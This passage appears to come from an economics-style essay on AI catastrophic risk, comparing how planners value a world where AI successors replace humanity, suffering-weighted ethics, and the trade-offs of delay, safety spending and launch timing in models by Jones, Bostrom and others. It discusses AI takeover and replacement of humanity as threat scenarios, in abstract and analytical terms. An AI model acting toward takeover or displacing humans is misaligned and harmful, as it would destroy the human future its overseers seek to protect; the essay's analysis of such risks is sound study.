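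Displacing aliens could also be a benefit if their civilization would be cruel. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, gives an example that counts only suffering. Aliens who settled our region would cause 1 unit, humans who kept control of their own expansion would cause 0.5, and anything that took over from the humans would cause 1. If humans have an even chance of keeping control, expansion from Earth causes 0.75 units on average, so it reduces suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75 percent. At Jones's discount rate, these effects are too distant to matter.

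### More suffering, or suffering that weighs more

A planner can assign the successor world a negative value for two reasons. The planner may predict that it would contain more suffering than happiness, which is a claim about what AI systems would do that evidence could change. Or the planner may make the ethical judgment that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness, in which case even a mostly happy world could have a negative value.

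Sotala and Gloor describe a reply to the prediction from Carl Shulman. Advanced civilizations could build computers that produced as much pleasure or as much suffering as possible from each unit of energy. If pleasure and suffering took the same amount of energy to produce, the total would depend mainly on which kind of computer somebody chose to build, and even a weak preference for kindness would lead to more pleasure than suffering. This argument is more reassuring about a world where some inhabitants care about others than about a world under one indifferent AI, where nobody might build the pleasant kind and pain could remain a by-product.

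In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) argues that suffering has priority and that it is wrong to create happiness when doing so causes suffering. Several ideas can support this priority. Prioritarians think that helping someone matters more the worse off they are. Some Buddhists and Epicureans regard happiness as the absence of suffering, so in their view creating a new happy being solves no existing problem. Others believe that no amount of pleasure can make up for torture. Classical utilitarians reject these views and hold that a miserable life is exactly as bad as a happy life is good.

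The table gives each future an invented amount of happiness and suffering, and then varies the weight on suffering.

| | Happiness | Suffering | Value, equal weights | Value, suffering counts triple | Value, suffering counts fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 120 | 20 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Good AI future | 135 | 10 | 125 | 105 | 85 |
| Successor world | 90 | 60 | 30 | −90 | −210 |
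| Successor ratio | | | 0.3 | −1.5 | −10.5 |
| Risk cutoff | | | 26% | 23% | 22% |

The successor ratio falls from 0.3 to −10.5, but the cutoff hardly changes, because a planner who cares more about suffering has more to fear from the successor world and more to gain from an AI that halves human suffering. If the good AI future instead contained 145 units of happiness and as much suffering as today's path, the cutoffs would be 26, 14 and 10 percent. A heavier weight on suffering therefore makes the planner much more cautious if AI would mostly make comfortable people happier, but not if it would cure painful diseases.

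Population size can create a similar asymmetry. The beginner's guide describes a common view in which each additional miserable life is equally bad, while each additional happy life adds less than the one before. Suppose a planner scores a population by taking the square root of the number of happy lives and subtracting one point for each miserable life. If 1 percent of lives are miserable, a population of 100 scores about 9, a population of 10,000 scores slightly below zero, and a population of a million scores about −9,000. On this view, the growth that could make an AI civilization more valuable than ours would eventually make it worse than nothing, even if 99 percent of its members were happy.

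Jones's utility function also treats gains and losses unequally. At a curvature of 2, flow utility (7 − 1/c) cannot exceed 7 but can fall without limit. It is zero at a seventh of today's American consumption and −93 at a hundredth. Many people live on less than a seventh of what Americans consume and consider their lives worth living, so the function is unreliable at low levels of consumption and should not be used to conclude that AI minds with few resources must be suffering.

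If no amount of happiness can compensate for torture, a successor world with any torture in it has, in effect, an infinitely negative value. The cutoff is then zero if the human futures contain no torture. They almost certainly would contain some, so the planner has to compare amounts. Suppose the human future without advanced AI contained 2 units of torture, the good AI future 1 and the successor world 100. Deploying AI would reduce the expected amount if the risk were below 1/99, or about 1 percent. Critics point out that people accept small risks of terrible injury for ordinary pleasures, such as when they drive to a restaurant. This suggests that most people do trade some risk of extreme suffering for happiness, at least when they bear the risk themselves.

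### A small chance of a very bad world

Few people are certain that AI successors would suffer, so the planner has to average over possibilities. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the successor world is worth nothing, a 30 percent chance that it is worth half as much as the human future without advanced AI, and a 10 percent chance that it is worth 1.2 times as much. The remaining 10 percent is a world of suffering with a ratio of −3. The average is

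0.5·0 + 0.3·0.5 + 0.1·1.2 + 0.1·(−3) = −0.03.

The good worlds are four times as likely as the suffering world, but the suffering world cancels out their value, so Jones's cutoff becomes 4.7 percent, close to the original 4.9. The cutoff would be 6.6 percent if the suffering world were worthless, and 2.9 percent if the ratio were −10 instead of −3.

A 1 percent chance of −30 or a 0.1 percent chance of −300 would contribute as much to the average as a 10 percent chance of −3. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well. The same is true of small chances of an enormous and happy AI civilization, so a planner who dismisses one possibility as too speculative should have a reason for keeping the other.

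Arguments point both ways on which extreme is more likely. One argument for the good extreme is that intelligent agents seldom want suffering for its own sake, and many want happiness, at least for themselves. The beginner's guide accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, but suggests that a wonderful future may need many things to go right at once, whereas a very bad one could have a simple cause. Both arguments are weaker for a misaligned AI that cares about neither happiness nor suffering, since its world might contain little of either.

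### The same worry about human futures

People who kept control of AI could cause many of the same harms. Human societies have run slave plantations and factory farms. In Victorian London, some opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth worried more about improper dreams than about pain. Leighton and Veldran (2026) warn in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that AI aligned with today's values could expand factory farming, spread the suffering of wild animals and create digital minds that suffer as a by-product.

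Tomasik made up numbers to compare suffering under a rogue AI with suffering under one that reflects human values. The numbers are in arbitrary units and leave out happiness.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering workers and subprograms | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects that people would consider crazy | −10 | not listed |
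| Simulations that people value, such as violent games | not listed | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | not listed | −15 |
| Wild animals and simulated nature | not listed | −3.2 |
| Unforeseen ways to create far more computation | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | not listed | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik estimates slightly more suffering under human control than under a rogue AI. People have more empathy, but they also have more interest in creating minds, and some enjoy cruelty. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the larger estimates, as Tomasik's warning about huge error bars implies. Still, an economist who subtracts suffering from the value of the successor world should check whether to subtract it from human futures as well.

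How suffering affects the tolerable risk depends on which futures contain it. In the simple gamble, suppose suffering lowers the value of any future containing it by 10 units. If only the successor world contains it, the cutoff falls from 20 to 18.5 percent. If every future with advanced AI contains it, including the good one, success is worth 115 and the cutoff falls to 12 percent. If people would eventually cause the same suffering without advanced AI, all three values drop by 10 and the cutoff returns to 20 percent, even though the successor world is still worth less than nothing.

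The human future could itself have a negative value. In the earlier table, if suffering counted seven times as much as happiness, the future without advanced AI would be worth −20, the good AI future 65 and the successor world −330. Dividing −330 by −20 gives a successor ratio of 16.5, which would normally describe a world far better than the human one, but here the successor world is far worse. The planner therefore has to use the original values instead of the ratio, which gives a cutoff of 85/395, or 22 percent.

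The ranking reverses if the AI systems feel nothing. Their world would then be worth 0, which is better than −20, so the planner would deploy AI at any risk. An ethical view that gives great weight to suffering can therefore lead to extreme caution or to none, depending on whether the AI systems can suffer.

Tomasik estimates a 70 percent chance that space settlement by humans or their descendants would increase total suffering, but does not recommend trying to prevent it. Many people are determined to settle space, so outright opposition would probably fail. Tomasik would rather bargain with them, accepting their expansion in return for stronger protections against suffering.

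## What each valuation implies for delay and safety spending

Besides accepting or refusing a risky technology, governments and AI developers can delay it or pay for research that makes it safer. Whether the reduction in risk justifies the delay or spending depends on how much value a catastrophe would destroy, which depends on the value of a world where AI has replaced humanity.

### Paying for a lower risk

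Deploying AI at a risk δ is worth (1−δ)·U₁ + δ·V, where U₁ is the value of the good AI future and V the value of the successor world. Lowering the risk by Δ therefore adds

Δ · (U₁ − V).

In the published models V is zero and the gain is Δ·U₁. Dividing the first gain by the second shows how much a value for successors changes the benefit of safety:

(U₁ − V) / U₁ = 1 − r(1−δ₀),

where r is the successor ratio and δ₀ the baseline cutoff.

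The same reasoning gives the longest delay a planner should accept. Take the simple gamble, with its values of 100 and 125, baseline cutoff of 20 percent and discount rate of 1 percent. Suppose that deploying now carries a 10 percent risk and that waiting D years would lower it to 9 percent. People live as they would without AI until then, so waiting postpones only the net gain from deployment,

G(δ) = (1−δ)·125 + δ·V − 100.

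The planner should wait if e^(−0.01D)·G(9%) is greater than G(10%).

| Successor ratio r | Benefit of safety, baseline cutoff 4.9% | Benefit of safety, baseline cutoff 20% | Longest delay to cut the risk from 10% to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.95 | 1.8 | 64 years |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.6 | 4.2 years |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1.6 years |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.1 years |

As r rises, the acceptable delay falls faster than the benefit of safety. Raising r from 0 to 1 in the simple gamble cuts the benefit to a fifth of its original value and the delay to less than an eighth. Valuable successors make a catastrophe less bad and deployment more attractive, so each year of waiting gives up more value.

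At parity, where AI successors and the human future without AI are both worth 100, the planner would still wait about a year because replacement would lose the extra 25 that success would bring. The reason to wait disappears only at a ratio of 1.25, where replacement is as good as success.

Halving the discount rate while keeping welfare per year the same would double every delay in the table.

### A year for ten points, a decade for one

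Barnett would clearly accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. He rejects the longer delay because nearly a billion people would die of disease and old age during it, and faster medical progress might have saved them.

Both conclusions follow from counting the deaths of people now alive. In a population of eight billion, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Delaying AI by a year to reduce the risk by ten points therefore saves 800 million lives in expectation, while up to 62 million people die because of the delay. Delaying it by a decade to reduce the risk by one point saves 80 million in expectation, while up to 620 million die, or more by Barnett's estimate. The break-even rate is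 roughly one year and four months of delay for each percentage point.

The second verdict depends on Barnett's valuation. In the simple gamble, a planner who gives successors no value would accept nine and a half years of delay to reduce the risk by one percentage point, which is almost the trade that Barnett rejects. A planner with a lower discount rate would accept Barnett's trade, because the reduction also protects everyone who might be born later. Barnett leaves later generations out of his calculation, partly because he expects AI systems to carry on civilization in their place and partly because he thinks nobody can predict effects so far ahead.

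The first verdict does not depend on this, because someone who values AI successors at zero would be even more willing than he is to accept a year's delay for a ten-point reduction in risk.

Barnett's support for faster AI development depends not only on his valuation but also on his beliefs that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would barely lower the probability. If the total risk is below 10 percent, no delay can reduce it by ten percentage points, so the trade he would accept is never available. Someone with the same values who thought the risk was 20 percent, and that two years of research would halve it, should favour the delay.

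Estimates of the risk differ enormously. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Barnett's post, guesses that the probability of human extinction in the next ten years is one in ten million. That amounts to 800 expected deaths, so eliminating the risk entirely would justify about seven minutes of delay. A 5 percent risk amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and eliminating it would justify about six and a half years. Neither calculation includes the value of AI civilizations.

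Barnett doubts that delay would help because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer as people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it, and he thinks AI is improving in the same way. This is good evidence about failures that people survive, but an extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake, so the method can prevent one only if smaller accidents give warning of it. The commenter titotal agrees that people learn from using a technology, but points out that they learn more easily when it changes gradually. Learning from use is therefore a reason to let development continue, but hardly a reason to speed it up.

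The harm from delay is also uncertain. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, notes that drugs take many years to reach patients even after researchers know what to make. If that lag is fixed, delaying AI by a year still delays cures by a year. Delay does less harm if trials, factories or politics would hold up the cures anyway.

### A safety budget for people now alive

Jones asks how much society should spend on reducing AI risk if it cares only about people now alive, which makes the successor ratio irrelevant. He takes the development of AI as given, so the spending improves safety without delaying AI.

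At a value of about $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than annual GDP per person. If that risk will arrive within 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 percent of income each year to remove it could be worthwhile. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

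Optimal spending also depends on how much the money reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline case, AI brings a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, optimal spending in his model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other inputs, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

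These recommendations are too high for the inputs. Jones calculates that removing all the removable risk is worth about 0.6 of a year's income per person. But spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years' income, more than the largest possible benefit. The January 2025 draft counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Including all ten years of cost reduces the baseline recommendation and most of the simulated ones to zero.

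With the full cost included and the other inputs unchanged, safety spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The best budget is about 8 percent of income a year at a 5 percent risk and 16 percent at a 10 percent risk. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. A population that cared only about itself and accepted either estimate should therefore still spend heavily.

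The successor ratio matters again once the planner values people not yet born. In one variant, Jones adds future generations that are as numerous as the people now alive and have whole lives ahead of them. At a 10 percent risk, this raises the corrected budget from 16 to about 30 percent of income. Suppose AI successors could replace those generations but could not make up for the deaths of living people. The best budget would then be about 25 percent if the successors were worth half as much as the future generations. If they were worth as much, it would fall to 16 percent, the amount justified by protecting living people alone.

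### An early launch for the same people

Bostrom also counts only people now alive, but asks when they should want superintelligence. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. In his simplest model, success raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 and failure kills everyone, so a launch is worthwhile if the probability of failure is below about 97 percent. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the cutoff would be 98.6 percent.

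Bostrom says that this probability refers to human extinction. Misaligned AI might take over without killing everyone, so he thinks the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher still, plausibly as high as 100 percent. That conclusion holds only if the survivors have lives worth living, which a permanent loss of control would put in doubt.

The simple model offers only two options, launching now or never. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safer AI, most of the extreme result disappears. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and h the rate at which research lowers the risk. The best policy is to wait until the risk has fallen to

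P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + h).

Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. At P the two effects balance.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
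| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31, but his formula gives 31.)

The 97 percent cutoff therefore applies only if safety research achieves nothing. If research can halve the risk every year, a planner with the same values waits until the risk is below 4 percent. The recommendations are most alarming when progress is slow, because waiting would then use up people's remaining years and reduce the risk only slightly.

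A discount rate of 3 percent lowers the cutoff without safety progress from 97 to 44 percent, because most of the 1,400 years then count for very little. If life after launch is twice as good, the cutoff rises back to 72 percent. Bostrom's recommended delays change less. When the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait is 9.4 years without discounting and 11.3 years with it. Doubling the quality of later life shortens the wait to 6.7 years. Adding a typical degree of aversion to gambling with one's lifespan lengthens it to 8.4 years, by which time the risk is about 21 percent.

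Safety research may also go faster once researchers can study the finished system. Bostrom models this as a few months of very rapid progress, a year of fairly rapid progress and then a long slowdown. If the initial risk is 50 percent, the best pause after the system is finished lasts between about four months and four years, and most often 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for building quickly and then pausing is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario where the system would normally be ten years away, a planner who could speed up development would build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

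Bostrom does not turn the slogan into a policy, because nobody controls the timing that precisely. A badly designed pause could push research into secret or military projects. It could also let computing power accumulate, making progress more sudden when the pause ended. An independent breakthrough against ageing would make waiting much less deadly. Bostrom notes that if the death rate from ageing fell by 90 percent within five years, people could wait 50 years for safer AI with fewer deaths than in ten years at today's rate.

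### Objections to the surgery comparison

Unlike a patient deciding on surgery, most people would have no say in the launch. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks requiring unanimous agreement would be too much, but developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a related complaint from the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit by saying that an analyst can work out what different choices would do for people without deciding who should choose. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but anyone who uses the calculation to justify a launch still has to answer Haggstrom's objection about consent.

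Kulveit also objects that, besides long and pleasant lives, living people want their children to do well and the world not to end. Concern for children favours a later launch, but Bostrom replies that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait. No similar concern offsets the wish for the world to continue, which Bostrom leaves for a separate analysis of existential risk.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objects that if earlier generations had followed the same rule, each would have risked the whole human future for a small chance of very long lives, and one of them would probably have lost that future. Bostrom replies that he is working out what one moral view implies, as philosophers often do, without endorsing it as the whole truth. He adds that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing every possible future person equally.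 Habryka accepts this but points out that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

The case for an early launch is sensitive to even a modest wish that humanity continue. One reader of Bostrom's post supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the wait before launch would grow from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would drop from about 19 percent to 6 percent, and people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

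For an impartial planner, the benefit of that sacrifice depends on the successor ratio. If AI successors would be as valuable as later human generations, waiting the extra ten years adds little value to the future. Someone who wants human beings in particular to continue gains just as much from waiting, whatever the ratio.

Another commenter compared the simple model with a bargain in which a launch would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give everyone else 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, so the launch would be worthwhile under the model. Most people would be horrified, even though, unlike extinction, this bargain would leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that people may object to such unequal results. The reply is reasonable, but it also means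 that a risk just under 97 percent should not be called tolerable without further argument.

### Spending money and spending time

Jones and Bostrom both consider only people who are alive today. Jones recommends large safety budgets, and Bostrom recommends an early launch. These recommendations are compatible because Jones considers how much money to spend on safety, while Bostrom considers how long to delay the launch for it.

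In Bostrom's undiscounted model, success is worth 1,400 years to each person, so removing one percentage point of risk before launch adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. When the risk is 20 percent, delaying the launch by a year subtracts about 27 years, because 2.5 percent of people die in the meantime and miss the benefits. A year of delay is therefore worthwhile only if it removes about two percentage points of risk. A payment that reduces risk without causing delay is well worth making, even if it removes only a small fraction of a point.

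Spending more on safety can also shorten the wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent, and heavier spending makes it fall by half each year instead of by a tenth. The best waiting time drops from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch drops from 19 percent to 3.4 percent. Life expectancy rises from about 910 years to about 1,230. People who want to live to see superintelligence therefore have a strong reason to fund safety research now, even if they oppose a long pause.

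The conflict returns if money cannot speed up the research, perhaps because experiments take a fixed time or few people have the skills. More safety then requires a longer delay, and older and sicker people have less time to wait. Bostrom points out that they should usually want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. On his analysis, a government that gave extra weight to the worst off would also launch sooner.

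### Which extinction to fear most

Valuing successors also affects how a planner divides a safety budget among dangers. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would probably leave a dead world, since today's AI systems cannot keep power stations running without people. The loss would be the full value of the human future, U₁. The loss from an AI takeover that led to replacement would be U₁ − V, so one percentage point of takeover risk is as bad as 1 − r(1−δ₀) points of pandemic risk, the same factor that measures the benefit of safety.

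With Jones's baseline cutoff of 4.9 percent, a percentage point of takeover risk is about twice as bad as a percentage point of pandemic risk when r is −1, half as bad when r is 0.5, and a twentieth as bad when r is 1. The planner then has to weight each danger by its probability. If takeover had a 5 percent chance and an extinction-level pandemic 0.5 percent, takeover would be the greater danger whenever r is below about 0.95. Someone who thinks AI successors would be worth 90 percent as much as humanity should still worry more about AI, because takeover is ten times as likely. If the two were equally likely, the pandemic would be the greater danger for any positive r, and takeover for any negative r.

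The ranking of AI takeover and pandemics changes less for someone who values AI successors as much as later human generations but does not let AI welfare make up for the deaths of living people. In Jones's calibration, a percentage point of takeover risk is then still about two thirds as bad as a percentage point of pandemic risk. Someone who counts only living people ranks the two dangers by probability alone, because everybody dies in both.

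AI can contribute to human extinction that leaves AI successors or to extinction that leaves none. A planner who expects AI successors to be valuable has particular reason to fear the second kind, which could result from the early AI-made biological weapon that worries Toby Tremlett. That planner should shift money from preventing AI takeover towards screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and restricting AI help with dangerous biology.

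Planners with high and negative ratios would also disagree about whether AI systems should be able to survive without people. If r is high, self-sufficient AI is valuable because it could carry on a civilization after a pandemic that killed everyone. If r is negative, a world with only AI is worse than a dead one. Systems that depend on human workers for power and repairs would then be safer, and would have more to lose by killing everyone.

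A planner who fears a world of suffering can also spend money on making a takeover less terrible. In the simple gamble, suppose the risk is 10 percent and the successor world is worth −100. Precautions could, for example, make an AI less likely to create minds in pain. If they raised the successor world's value to zero, they would add 10 to expected welfare, as much as lowering the probability of takeover by about four and a half percentage points. A planner who counts only living people would pay to lower the probability, but would fund the precautions only if they also helped human survivors.
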